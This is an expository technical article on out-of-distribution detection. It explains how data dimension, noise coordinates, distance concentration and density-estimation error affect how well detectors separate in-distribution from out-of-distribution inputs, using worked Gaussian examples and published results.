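# How dimension affects the separability of in-distribution and out-of-distribution data

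## What it means to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution data

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained model comes from the same source as the training data. It is needed because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its classes, and neural networks often do so with high confidence even when the input belongs to none of them. With a working detector, a driving system could hand control back to the human when the camera picks up an object that never appeared in training.

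In-distribution (ID) data come from the distribution that produced the training set, written p_in. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from some other distribution, p_out, which the builder of an OOD detector does not know. For example, CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 photographs, each 32 pixels on a side, of ten kinds of object from airplanes to trucks. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, further photographs of the same ten kinds are ID. The classifier will answer with one of those ten even when the photograph shows an apple. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark suite for detectors, uses apples and mountains as examples of what such a system should reject.

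The boundary between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) data is not always sharp. An input is clearly OOD when it belongs to a class absent from the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give the example of a cat-or-dog classifier shown a frog, which it cannot label correctly. They also brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps. Their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% at the lowest setting to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, but there is no clear point at which the images stop being ID. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the appearance of new classes semantic shift and a change in how the inputs look covariate shift. Most work on detection targets semantic shift.

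Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work, so they propose one. They count a distribution as OOD if, for any share short of 100%, some region contains more than that share of the OOD probability and none of the ID probability. This definition implies perfect separation, but only for pairs of input and label. CIFAR-10 has no photographs labeled "apple", for example, so apple photographs paired with their label meet the condition trivially, as does any other new class. A detector, however, receives the photograph without the label. Whether photographs alone can be separated remains open, and dimension affects the answer.

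### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

A detector computes a score S(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold λ. Let a high score mean ID-like: accept x if S(x) ≥ λ, otherwise flag it. The usual threshold lets through 95% of ID data, which the builder can arrange without any OOD data. Suppose a detector has produced ten scores:

| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| ID points | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 |
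| OOD points | 0.75, 0.40, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID point scores higher than a random OOD point. The curve plots the share of accepted ID points against the share of accepted OOD points as the threshold moves. Five points of each kind make 25 pairs. The ID points at 0.90 and 0.80 score higher than all five OOD points, those at 0.70 and 0.60 score higher than four, and the one at 0.30 scores higher than three. The ID point therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Perfect separation gives 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that OOD points tend to score higher than ID points.

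FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD points that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID points. With only five ID points, the detector must accept all five to reach 95%. This sets λ to 0.30, so the detector also accepts the OOD points at 0.75 and 0.40, and FPR95 is 40%.

Raising the lowest ID score from 0.30 to 0.50 increases AUROC from 0.84 to 0.88 but cuts FPR95 from 40% to 20%, because FPR95 depends on the least ID-like few percent of the ID data. Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so taking the logarithm of every score or multiplying every score by a million changes neither.

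Papers differ in which group they count as "positive", which matters when comparing their results. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats ID points as positive, while its successor (Zhang and colleagues) treats OOD points as positive. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it can change FPR95. With OOD as positive, FPR95 taken literally would be the share of ID points that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD points, which is 60% on the toy list rather than 40%. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical-imaging benchmark, treats OOD as positive but still sets the threshold at 95% of ID data, so its figures keep the usual meaning.

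Results also depend heavily on which OOD data the tester picks. Near-OOD data closely resemble the ID data, and far-OOD data clearly differ from them. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects as near, and digits, textures and scenery as far. In *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023) report results for a detector that scores inputs by their distance to nearby training points. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, its FPR95 is 18.5% on far-OOD data and 58.3% on near-OOD data. Its AUROC changes less, falling from 0.964 to 0.879.

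The labels "near" and "far" are rough. For ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD sets by how badly detectors did on them instead of by resemblance, so "near" means "hard to detect". They class the iNaturalist photographs as far, while the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists them as near. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use a geometric definition that avoids this ambiguity. They call OOD data far if the supports of the two distributions, meaning the regions where they place their probability, are more than some fixed distance τ apart.

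### Density as a score

Probability density is probability per unit of volume, so a small region of volume v around x contains about p_in(x)·v of the ID probability. A density-based detector uses p_in(x) as its score, accepting x if p_in(x) ≥ λ and flagging it otherwise. This is called the level-set rule because the accepted points form a level set of the density. For example, if the ID data follow a one-dimensional standard normal distribution, 95% of them lie between −1.96 and 1.96. The density at either endpoint is 0.058, so a detector with λ = 0.058 accepts exactly that interval.

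The rule is appealing because it requires no information about p_out. Morteza and Li (2021) adopt it as their "ideal classifier" in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, after noting that nobody can train an ordinary two-class classifier without examples of the second class.

The builder does not know p_in either, but can estimate it or use a stand-in. A fitted Gaussian summarises the training data with a mean and a covariance matrix. Its score is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the mean in units of the data's spread in each direction, and a short distance means ID. A kernel density estimate places a small smooth bump on every training point and adds the bumps up. Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far x is from, say, its tenth-closest training point, and this distance tends to be short where the density is high. A deep generative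 model is a neural network that learns to imitate the training data, and some kinds also return a density for any input.

A score can replace the density if it ranks points in the same order. The Mahalanobis distance does this for a single Gaussian. When the data has several classes, each with its own Gaussian, the distance to the nearest class mean does not preserve the density's ranking. Morteza and Li derive a corrected score that does, but it did not improve detection in their experiments. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and six OOD sets, average FPR95 was 57.03% with the correction and 57.01% with the plain Mahalanobis distance.

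### Three questions inside "separable"

Calling two kinds of data separable can mean an answer of yes to any of these:

1. Can someone who knows both distributions tell their samples apart? How well this can go is the optimal separability of the pair.
2. Can someone who knows only the true ID density do it?
3. Can someone who has only a finite sample of ID data, and must estimate the density from it?

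If both distributions are known, the best score is the likelihood ratio, p_in(x)/p_out(x). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score accepts fewer OOD points while accepting the same share of ID points. The density score, p_in(x), is proportional to this ratio only if p_out is constant, meaning that OOD data are spread evenly over the space. Otherwise, the density score may separate ID from OOD data less well than the ratio does.

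The level-set rule sometimes performs almost as well as the likelihood ratio. This happens, for example, when the ID data follow a standard normal distribution and the OOD data follow the same distribution shifted 3 units to the right. The level-set rule accepts points between −1.96 and 1.96, which include 95% of the ID data and 15% of the OOD data. The likelihood ratio flags only points above 1.645, because the OOD data lie to the right. It also accepts 95% of the ID data, but only 9% of the OOD data. The AUROC is 0.967 for the level-set rule and 0.983 for the likelihood ratio.

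If the OOD curve is also centred at zero but is ten times narrower than the ID curve, the likelihood ratio flags points close to the centre as OOD and reaches an AUROC of 0.94. The density score is highest at those same points, so its AUROC is 0.06. This is far worse than guessing, even though the density is exact and the distributions are largely distinguishable. The example looks contrived in one dimension, but less so in high dimension, where nearly all samples fall in a typical set that can lie well away from the density's peak.

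Estimation error has little effect in either example. A hundred ID samples are enough to estimate the centre of the bell curve to within about 0.1, which hardly changes the accepted interval. The density is much harder to estimate in many dimensions, so a detector that uses the estimate can fail where one that uses the true density would have worked.

Perfect detection is impossible when the ID and OOD supports overlap. When they don't overlap, someone who knew both distributions would never err, but Garov and Chaudhuri show that no learning procedure that receives only ID samples can succeed for every such pair, because any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many ID distributions. If the learner may assume that a gap of at least τ separates the supports and that the ID support has a bounded diameter, then a fixed number of samples suffices for any given target error.

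On real data p_in and p_out are unknown, so researchers approximate optimal separability by training a classifier on ID data and on OOD data that a detector would not normally see, then testing it on held-out examples of both. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) does this with a linear classifier, which it calls an Oracle, on the features of four ImageNet networks (the numbers a network computes from an image just before it picks a class). *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) uses the AUROC of a similar linear probe to check whether a benchmark is too easy to be worth using. A high result on held-out data is good evidence that the features separate the two groups, but a low one is weaker evidence that they do not, because a linear probe can only use a direction along which one group tends to lie further than the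 other. On the narrow bell curve inside the wide one, it would get an AUROC of 0.5, even though 0.94 is achievable.

Theoretical analyses can also leave out one of the three questions. Ghosal and colleagues split the performance of a nearest-neighbour detector into a true density gap and an estimation error that reduces it, which cleanly separates questions 2 and 3. But they define the OOD region as the region where p_in falls below λ. This definition excludes OOD data at points of high ID density, as in the narrow-curve example, so their analysis does not address question 1.

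### Ambient, intrinsic and feature dimension

"Dimension" can also mean several things. The ambient dimension, written d, is the number of coordinates in each data point. A CIFAR-10 image, with three colour values per pixel, has an ambient dimension of 3,072. The intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the data vary near a given point. For example, the points (sin t, sin 2t, ..., sin 100t), with t running from 0 to 1, have an ambient dimension of 100 but an intrinsic dimension of 1, because changing t moves them along a curve. The feature dimension is the number of values a neural network's last hidden layer outputs. If a network with 512 such values processes these points, the feature dimension is 512, although the outputs still trace out a curve.

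Intrinsic dimension is harder to define because it can depend on scale. If data lie along a curve in a hundred-dimensional space, adding a little independent noise to each coordinate makes them vary in all hundred directions at small scales, though they still look like a curve at larger scales. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) uses a local version, the number of directions that the data explore in a neighbourhood of feature space. The choice between intrinsic dimension and the number of recorded attributes matters because, as von Brünken and Zimek point out in a technical report on outlier detection, intrinsic dimension better explains the loss of contrast between distances.

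Adding coordinates to the data can never lower optimal separability, since someone who knows both distributions can ignore the new coordinates. Any harm they do must come from the score or the estimate. The phrase "curse of dimensionality" obscures this because it is used for several different problems. *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data* (Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel, 2012) criticizes this indiscriminate use and lists the concentration of distances, irrelevant attributes that conceal relevant ones, and the amount of computation required. Density scores have two more problems. Estimating a density takes more samples as dimension grows, and a density can peak away from where most of its samples fall. Ghosal and colleagues first describe the curse as the concentration of distances and later as error in the density estimate, but a remedy for one may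 not fix the other.

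## How added noise dimensions hide a fixed difference

Extra dimensions can ruin a detector even when it uses the exact ID density and nothing has to be estimated. In a simple Gaussian example, ID data follow N(0, I_d), which means d independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. OOD data follow N(μ, I_d), the same distribution shifted by a vector μ whose length r stays fixed as d grows. If μ points along the first coordinate, all the others have the same distribution in both groups, so each new coordinate adds only noise.

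With d = 1 and r = 3, these are the two shifted bell curves from the previous section.

### The density score as dimension grows

The logarithm of the ID density at x is −|x|²/2 minus a constant, (d/2) ln 2π. Ranking points from highest to lowest density is therefore the same as ranking them from smallest to largest squared distance from the ID mean, |x|² = x₁² + ... + x_d².

For an ID point, each term of |x|² is the square of a standard normal variable, so it has mean 1 and variance 2. The terms are independent, so |x|² has mean d and variance 2d.

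For an OOD point, we can rotate the axes so that μ lies along the first one, which changes neither distances nor the distribution of the noise. The first coordinate is then r + z, with z standard normal, and its square is r² + 2rz + z². This square has mean r² + 1 and variance 4r² + 2, because z and z² are uncorrelated. The other d − 1 coordinates each contribute a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. In total, |x|² has mean d + r² and variance 2d + 4r².

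Both sums are close to normal when d is large. The difference in squared distance between a random OOD point and a random ID point has mean r² and variance 4d + 4r², so

AUROC ≈ Φ( r² / √(4d + 4r²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For FPR95, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID points is d + 1.645√(2d), and the share of OOD points below it is

FPR95 ≈ Φ( (1.645√(2d) − r²) / √(2d + 4r²) ).

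The table's entries are calculated from these formulas for a shift of length r = 10, not measured in an experiment. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| d | Squared distance, ID | Squared distance, OOD | AUROC of density score | FPR95 of density score | AUROC of likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 ± 14 | 200 ± 24 | 1.00 | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 ± 45 | 1,100 ± 49 | 0.93 | 29% | 1.00 |
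| 10,000 | 10,000 ± 141 | 10,100 ± 143 | 0.69 | 82% | 1.00 |

(The normal approximation is poorest for the 0.1% entry, where the exact value is lower still.)

The shift adds 100 to the average squared distance in every row. The noise coordinates add d to the average for both groups, which a detector can offset by moving its threshold. But they also add random variation with a standard deviation of √(2d), which makes the groups harder to separate as d grows. The shift is about seven times this standard deviation at d = 100, but smaller than it at d = 10,000. A smaller shift becomes hard to detect at a lower d. With r = 3, the AUROC falls from 0.967 at d = 1 to about 0.67 at d = 100 and 0.52 at d = 10,000.

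This effect occurs even without estimation error. A detector that had to fit the ID mean and covariance from data would have that error as well.

### Why the likelihood ratio keeps its performance

The logarithm of p_in(x)/p_out(x) is (|x − μ|² − |x|²)/2. Multiplying out the first square cancels |x|² and leaves

r²/2 − μ·x,

where μ·x is the inner product of μ and x. The score depends on x only through its position along the direction of μ. Along that direction ID points follow N(0, 1) and OOD points follow N(r, 1), whatever d is. The AUROC is therefore Φ(r/√2) in every dimension, or 0.983 for r = 3 and 1 minus about a trillionth for r = 10. The noise in the other d − 1 directions never enters the score.

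The difference between the groups is still in the data at d = 10,000, but the density score doesn't use the direction of μ. A few OOD examples can give a useful estimate of that direction. One method is to average n of them and score new points by their position along the line from the ID mean to that average. The average is μ plus noise of length about √(d/n), so the groups lie about r²/√(r² + d/n) apart along this line. With r = 10 and d = 10,000, one OOD example gives an AUROC of about 0.76 and ten give about 0.98, compared with 0.69 for the density score.

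This works only because all OOD points share the same shift. If each OOD point instead has its own shift, still of length 10 but in a random direction, the OOD distribution is the same in every direction. The likelihood ratio then depends only on |x| and falls steadily as |x| grows, so squared distance is the best possible score. In this case, optimal separability is down to 0.69 at d = 10,000, and no number of OOD examples would raise it. A drop in separability can therefore come from the score or from the data, depending on how the OOD data are distributed, and the table's density column cannot show which.

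### The shift must grow like the fourth root of the dimension

The density score's AUROC stays constant only if the argument of Φ does. When d is much larger than r², that argument is close to r²/(2√d), so r² has to grow in proportion to √d, and r in proportion to d^(1/4). To reach an AUROC of 0.95, the density score requires a shift of 6.2 at d = 100, 18.3 at d = 10,000 and 57.4 at d = 1,000,000, while the likelihood ratio requires a shift of 2.3 in all three cases.

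The fourth root also appears in the statistical theory of signal detection, which concerns how strong a signal must be before any test can find it in noise. Yuri Ingster founded much of this theory in three 1993 papers. *Adaptive minimax testing in inverse Gaussian sequence space models* (2020) credits them with essentially introducing the classical definition of an asymptotic rate of testing, which is how fast the smallest detectable signal shrinks as the noise does. Baraud's *Non asymptotic minimax rates of testing in signal detection* (2000) gives bounds that hold at any fixed noise level.

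Baraud's problem starts from a single noisy vector and asks whether its mean is zero. This is the same as classifying one test point in the two-cloud example, where an ID point is noise alone and an OOD point is noise plus μ. The bound is a minimax result, so it concerns the worst direction the shift could take. Let α be the share of ID points that a test flags. Then no test can guarantee to miss fewer than a share δ of OOD points against every shift whose squared length is

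√( 2d · ln(1 + 4(1 − α − δ)²) ).

The squared length of the shift again grows like √d, so its length grows like the fourth root of d. Baraud also shows that rejecting when the squared distance is large achieves this rate up to a constant. If the shift can point in any direction, no other use of the ID density will improve on this rate.

For r = 10, d = 10,000 and α = 5%, the formula gives δ = 55%, so every test that flags 5% of ID points misses at least 55% of OOD points for some direction of the shift. The random-direction example gives a higher bound, because squared distance is the best score there and still misses 82% of OOD points. Any other test that flags 5% of ID points must therefore miss at least 82% on average over directions, so a test that misses fewer in some directions must miss more in others.

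A detector built on an assumption about the form of the shift can avoid the fourth-root requirement. Baraud analyses shifts that affect only k of the d coordinates, at unknown positions. If k is well below √d, the shift's squared length needs to be only of order k ln d for detection. Once k reaches √d, the required squared length levels off at order √d, and knowing that the shift is sparse no longer helps.

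Suppose d = 10,000 and a shift of 10 falls entirely on one coordinate. A detector can score each point by its largest coordinate in absolute value, which is below about 4.6 for 95% of ID points. An OOD point has one coordinate near 10, so this detector catches practically all OOD points, while squared distance misses 82% of them. But if the same shift is spread evenly over all coordinates, each moves by only 0.1 and the largest-coordinate score is useless.

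Knowing where the shift can occur helps even more. If it can occur only in 100 particular coordinates, a detector can compute the squared distance on those alone, and its performance will match the table's first row no matter how many other coordinates there are.

### Why extra coordinates cannot lower optimal separability

Someone who knows both distributions can ignore a new coordinate, so the best rule on d + 1 coordinates does at least as well as the best rule on d. This holds for any distributions and for both AUROC and FPR95.

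Adding a coordinate of pure noise does not change optimal separability. Suppose the new coordinate z is independent of the others and has the same density q(z) in both groups. The ID density becomes p_in(x)q(z) and the OOD density becomes p_out(x)q(z), so q(z) cancels in the likelihood ratio. It remains in the density score, whose logarithm becomes ln p_in(x) + ln q(z). For standard normal noise, each new coordinate adds 1/2 to the variance of the log density. With 9,900 such coordinates, the added variance is 4,950, and the density score's separability drops from the value in the first row of the table to the value in the last.

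A coordinate that looks like noise can still help separate ID from OOD data. Suppose the first coordinate follows N(0, 1) for ID points and N(1, 1) for OOD points, which allows an AUROC of 0.76. The second follows N(0, 1) in both groups, so it cannot separate them on its own. But if its correlation with the noise in the first is 0.99, subtracting it from the first removes nearly all of that noise, and the AUROC rises above 0.999. Testing coordinates one at a time would have led us to discard the second.

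In the random-direction example, optimal separability falls as d grows because the same squared shift of 100 is spread over more coordinates. The first 100 coordinates contain all of it at d = 100, but only about 1 on average at d = 10,000, so they become less informative. This is consistent with the argument because the larger problem changes the original coordinates as well as adding new ones.

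### When every coordinate shifts

So far the total shift has stayed fixed. Now suppose that each coordinate shifts by the same amount δ, so that every new coordinate brings some evidence along with its noise. The squared length is r² = dδ², and the AUROC of the density score becomes

AUROC ≈ Φ( √d · δ² / (2√(1 + δ²)) ).

Separation improves as d grows. For δ = 0.3, the density score's AUROC rises from 0.67 at d = 100 to 0.91 at d = 1,000 and above 0.9999 at d = 10,000, while its FPR95 falls from 82% to 37% and then to practically zero. The same score failed before, but it works here because the signal now grows in proportion to d and the fluctuation only in proportion to √d.

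Between these extremes, let m of the d coordinates shift by δ and the rest contain only noise. Then r² = mδ², and detection depends on the size of mδ² relative to √d. With δ held fixed, detection improves with dimension if the number of shifted coordinates grows faster than √d and deteriorates if it grows more slowly. At d = 10,000, √d is 100, so detection can succeed even when only a small minority of the coordinates shift.

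Lee and Jeon (2025) prove a result of this kind in *DOD* (short for "distance of distances") for finding outliers in a small sample with very many coordinates. The method computes the distances between all n points, a few of which are unlabelled outliers. For each pair of points, it then compares their distances to all the other points. If the two points have similar distances to the others, their distance of distances is small. These second-level distances form a matrix, and a point's outlier score measures how far its row lies from the median row.

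In the theorem, n is fixed and d goes to infinity. An inlier's score divided by √d tends to zero, and an outlier's tends to a constant that is generally positive. The probability that every outlier scores higher than every inlier then goes to 1.

The theorem requires the coordinates to have bounded fourth moments, which rules out very heavy tails. The squared means and the variances, averaged over coordinates, must converge as d grows. It must be possible to order the coordinates so that those far apart are nearly independent. The squared difference between the two means, also averaged over coordinates, must converge to a limit, δ². Lee and Jeon state the guarantee for cases where δ² is not zero or where the average variances of inliers and outliers differ. The method also needs inliers to be the majority, because otherwise the median row would not describe them.

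A fixed shift fails this test because its average squared difference is r²/d, which tends to zero. If the variances are also equal, the theorem gives no guarantee. For comparison, with a shift of δ = 0.3 in every dimension and d = 10,000, two inliers are typically 141.4 apart, while an inlier and an outlier are 144.6 apart. Both distances have a standard deviation of about 1, which stays about the same as d grows, while the gap between them grows like √d. With a fixed shift of 10, the gap at d = 10,000 is only 0.35, and it shrinks as d grows.

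The stated guarantee also has an exception. With a single outlier, the margin is proportional to the absolute difference between √2·σ_I and √(σ_I² + σ_O² + δ²), where σ_I² and σ_O² are the average variances of inliers and outliers. This difference is zero when σ_O² + δ² equals σ_I². For example, if the inliers have variance 1, an outlier with variance 0.91 and a shift of 0.3 per coordinate lies as far from the inliers as they lie from each other. A score based on distances can therefore fail to detect a difference that is present in every coordinate, even though such a difference makes the groups easy to separate in principle.

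The choice of statistic also matters when testing whether a whole sample of each kind comes from the same distribution. Chen (2026), in *Cursive*, compares four tests on two Gaussian samples of 100 points each. The second distribution has the same shape as the first, but its spread is larger by a factor of 1 + 1/√d, which approaches 1 as the dimension d grows. Three of the tests, including one that joins nearby points by edges and counts the edges between the samples, lose much of their power by d = 30,000. The fourth uses the same edges but counts those within each sample separately, and its power stays close to 1.

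According to Chen, the between-sample count fails because of the geometry of the two samples. In high dimension, the wider sample forms an outer shell so sparse that many of its points have their nearest neighbours in the inner sample. Edges within the inner sample become more common than chance would predict, and edges within the outer sample become less common. These changes largely cancel out, so the number of edges between samples stays close to what chance would predict.

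For single test points, the density score detects this change of spread as well as any score can. Both clouds have the same centre and shape, so the likelihood ratio, like the density, depends only on Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC stays near 0.84 at every large d.

### Distance concentration

Discussions of dimension and detection often start from another fact, that distances in high dimension become nearly equal. The standard reference is *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1999), which compares the distances from a query point to the nearest and farthest of a fixed number of data points. If the variance of the distance divided by the square of its mean tends to zero as d grows, then the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest tends to 1. The same result holds if some fixed power of the distance meets this condition instead.

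Independent Gaussian coordinates meet the condition. The squared distance between two points from N(0, I_d) has mean 2d and variance 8d, so its relative variance is 2/d. The standard deviation of the distance itself stays near 1 while the typical distance grows like √(2d).

Beyer and colleagues simulated a million points with independent, uniformly distributed coordinates. In one dimension, the farthest point was on the order of ten million times as far from the query point as the nearest. The ratio was six orders of magnitude smaller in ten dimensions and about 4 in twenty. It fell almost the same way in another of their datasets, even though every coordinate there correlates with every other and later coordinates vary more.

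The condition can also fail. If all coordinates are copies of one another, the points lie on a line and the problem remains one-dimensional however many copies there are. In the simulation, points on a plane inside a space of up to 100 dimensions behaved much like one- or two-dimensional data. Clustered data are another exception if the query falls inside a cluster, because that cluster is then clearly closer than the rest. For a query outside every cluster, the choice of nearest cluster is again meaningless.

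That last case is a problem for a search engine, which has to return the most similar item, but it can help an OOD detector. An ID point has close neighbours in its own cluster and an OOD point may have none, so the distance to the nearest neighbour can separate them even when the neighbour's identity is uninformative.

Concentration also occurs in both Gaussian examples, with opposite results for detection. At d = 10,000, ID points lie at 100 ± 0.7 from the ID mean. OOD points with a fixed shift of 10 lie at 100.5 ± 0.7, and those with a shift of 0.3 in every coordinate lie at 104.4 ± 0.7. The contrast is poor in both cases by the standard of Beyer and colleagues, since even the larger difference is under 5% of the distance. But AUROC and FPR95 depend on the gap measured in standard deviations, which is less than one in the first case and about six in the second. Detection works in the second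 case because concentration keeps each group close to its typical distance.

Poor contrast makes it hard to set a distance threshold by hand. Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) warn in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, a conference tutorial based on their survey, that a small change in radius can determine whether a search returns no points or all of them. Rankings by distance may still be good. An OOD detector that sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of ID distances avoids the problem because the threshold's scale comes from the data.

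Ghosal and colleagues use concentration to argue that nearest-neighbour OOD detection should suffer in high dimension. They imagine 50,000 points spread uniformly over a 2,048-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube that contains ten of the points must have sides of about 0.9958, so the neighbourhood covers almost the full range of every coordinate. The arithmetic is right, but it describes only ID points. Detection depends on whether OOD points have still more distant neighbours, which the calculation doesn't address.

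### Relevant and irrelevant attributes

If concentration occurs both when detection works and when it fails, something else must explain the failures. Houle, Kriegel and colleagues (2010) argue in *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?* that the failures depend on how many attributes (coordinates) differ between the groups. They call an attribute relevant to a cluster if its values for points in that cluster follow the cluster's own normal distribution. The values of irrelevant attributes are uniform noise between 0 and 1.

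Their main experiments use 10,000 artificial points in 100 clusters, with dimension rising from 10 to 640. In one series every attribute is relevant to every cluster, and in another only the first ten are. Each dataset contains all the attributes of the lower-dimensional ones, so going from 10 to 640 dimensions in the second series keeps the ten relevant attributes and adds 630 of noise. The second series therefore repeats the fixed-shift example with clusters in place of a single Gaussian.

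To measure separation, Houle and colleagues rank all points by their distance from a given point and compute the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a member of the same cluster ranks closer than a member of another. At 640 dimensions, the clusters are easy to separate when all attributes are relevant, but when only ten are relevant, the average area is below 0.6, not much better than guessing. The contrast between nearest and farthest distances declines as dimension grows in both cases, so concentration cannot explain why one is easier to separate than the other.

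The √d rule from the Gaussian case fits this pattern. The square root of 640 is about 25, which is more than ten relevant attributes but far fewer than 640. The comparison is rough because the relevant attributes in these data vary widely in how well they separate the clusters.

Houle and colleagues also tried a second-stage distance that counts how many near neighbours two points share. It improved the ranking where the original distance already carried some information, but the ranking was still poor when only ten of 640 attributes were relevant.

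The experiment concerns finding members of the same cluster, which is not quite OOD detection. Zimek and colleagues study a closer case, a single outlier in a large Gaussian sample. In one test, the outlier sits two standard deviations from the mean in every coordinate, and the number of coordinates grows from 1 to 1,000. In one dimension, the outlier is unremarkable because about one ID point in 22 lies further out. In 100 dimensions, its squared distance from the mean is 400, while those of ID points average 100, with a standard deviation of 14. Zimek and colleagues conclude that outliers of this kind become more pronounced with dimension, and that concentration itself is not the main problem.

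In another test they fix the dimension at 100 and vary how many coordinates are relevant. The outlier is two standard deviations from the mean in the relevant coordinates and takes ordinary random values in the rest. They score points with the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. They find that irrelevant attributes can mask the outlier. The effect is easy to calculate for squared distance, which averages 100 + 3m for an outlier with m relevant coordinates. The average is 115 with five relevant coordinates, well within the ordinary range for ID points, and 160 with twenty, more than four standard deviations above the ID mean.

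Others have also objected to reading too much into the concentration of distances. In *Efficient Approximation of Nearest-Neighbor Queries over Large Databases*, Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger argue that the case against nearest neighbours in high dimension rests on overly restrictive assumptions about the data. In related work, they showed that neighbours remain meaningful when distances between clusters are large compared with distances inside them. *The Curse Revisited* (Vandaele, 2022) derives conditions under which noisy data keep their true neighbour relations even though distances concentrate. It also locates a transition beyond which neighbours become random. In experiments, common dimensionality reduction methods began to fail at the same transition.

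The obvious remedy is to drop the irrelevant attributes, but it is hard to know which ones to drop, and Zimek and colleagues point out that different outliers may stand out in different attributes. Ghosal and colleagues cite Houle and colleagues' argument as the motive for their own detector. During training, their network learns to predict each class from a limited number of features, the ones that contribute most to that class's output. They add that keeping too few features would lose information needed to separate ID from OOD data.

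However, a feature's relevance to the class is only a proxy for its relevance to OOD detection. A feature that doesn't help distinguish dogs from birds may be the one that distinguishes an unfamiliar object from both. ID data alone isn't enough to tell such a feature from noise.

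## Why densities are hard to estimate in high dimension

The Gaussian examples so far gave the detector the exact ID density, but a real detector must estimate it from n training points. The number of points needed depends on what the builder assumes about the density. It grows exponentially with the dimension d if the builder assumes only that the density is smooth. A modest multiple of d can be enough if the builder assumes a Gaussian, though errors in the fit still affect the score.

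### Kernel estimates and the choice of bandwidth

A kernel density estimate places a bump on each training point X₁, ..., X_n and averages the bumps:

p̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ h^(−d) · K(|x − X_i| / h).

K is the shape of the bump, often a bell curve, and the bandwidth h is its width. *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis* (Silverman, 1986) illustrates the choice of h with 200 points drawn from a density with two peaks. A narrow bandwidth produces spurious detail, and a wide one hides that there are two peaks.

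The error of the estimate has two parts. The estimate averages the density over a region of width h, which flattens peaks and fills in valleys. This bias is of order h² if the density has bounded second derivatives. The estimate also varies from sample to sample, because only about n·h^d points fall in the region, and this variance is of order 1/(n·h^d). Up to constants, the mean squared error is therefore

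h⁴ + 1/(n·h^d).

A smaller h reduces the bias but increases the variance. The best compromise is h proportional to n^(−1/(4+d)), which gives an error of order n^(−4/(4+d)). Halving the error takes about 2.4 times as many points in one dimension, 11 times as many in ten dimensions and 67 million times as many in a hundred. *Density Estimation*, a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, includes a matching lower bound, which means no estimator has a faster worst-case rate over densities this smooth.

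The best bandwidth also widens with dimension, as the textbook section *Bandwidth selection* points out. If we ignore constants, the best bandwidth for n = 5,000 is 0.18 in one dimension, 0.54 in ten and 0.92 in a hundred. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, the bumps in a hundred dimensions are nearly as wide as the data. *Feasibility of Multivariate Density Estimates* (Scott and Wand, 1991) found that, in all dimensions, the best bandwidth at a given point is nearly the same for absolute error as for squared error.

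The rate alone gives a rough idea of the sample sizes needed. *The curse of dimensionality*, a chapter of online course notes, calculates how many points in higher dimensions would give the same accuracy as 100 points in one dimension. It takes about six times as many in three dimensions and over six hundred times as many in eight.

For a standard normal density and a bell-shaped kernel, the error can be calculated exactly. At the peak, the mean squared error relative to the squared true density is

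[1 − (1 + h²)^(−d/2)]² + (1/n) · [h^(−d)·(2 + h²)^(−d/2) − (1 + h²)^(−d)].

The table shows how many points it takes to get this below 0.1 with the best choice of h. A value of 0.1 still means a typical error of almost a third of the true density.

| Dimension | Points required |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 5 | 768 |
| 10 | 842,000 |
| 20 | 19 trillion |

The relative error is larger where the density is low, because fewer points fall nearby, and a detector's threshold usually lies in such a region. Silverman illustrates this with the lengths of 86 spells of psychiatric treatment, most of them short and a few very long. A bandwidth of 20 days gives a noisy estimate for the long spells. Increasing it to 60 days still leaves a slight bump there, but already exaggerates the spread of the short spells.

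### An inaccurate density can still rank points well

These sample sizes are for estimating the value of the density. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on how the estimate ranks points, and the ranking can be much easier to get right.

If the ID data follow N(0, I_d) and the kernel is Gaussian with bandwidth h, the kernel estimate is on average the density of N(0, (1 + h²)I_d). This can be far from the true density, but it ranks all points in the same order. With a very wide bandwidth, the estimate from a finite sample ranks points by their distance from the sample mean, which is almost the correct ranking even with a few hundred points. The bias therefore does not hurt the ranking, and the variance nearly disappears.

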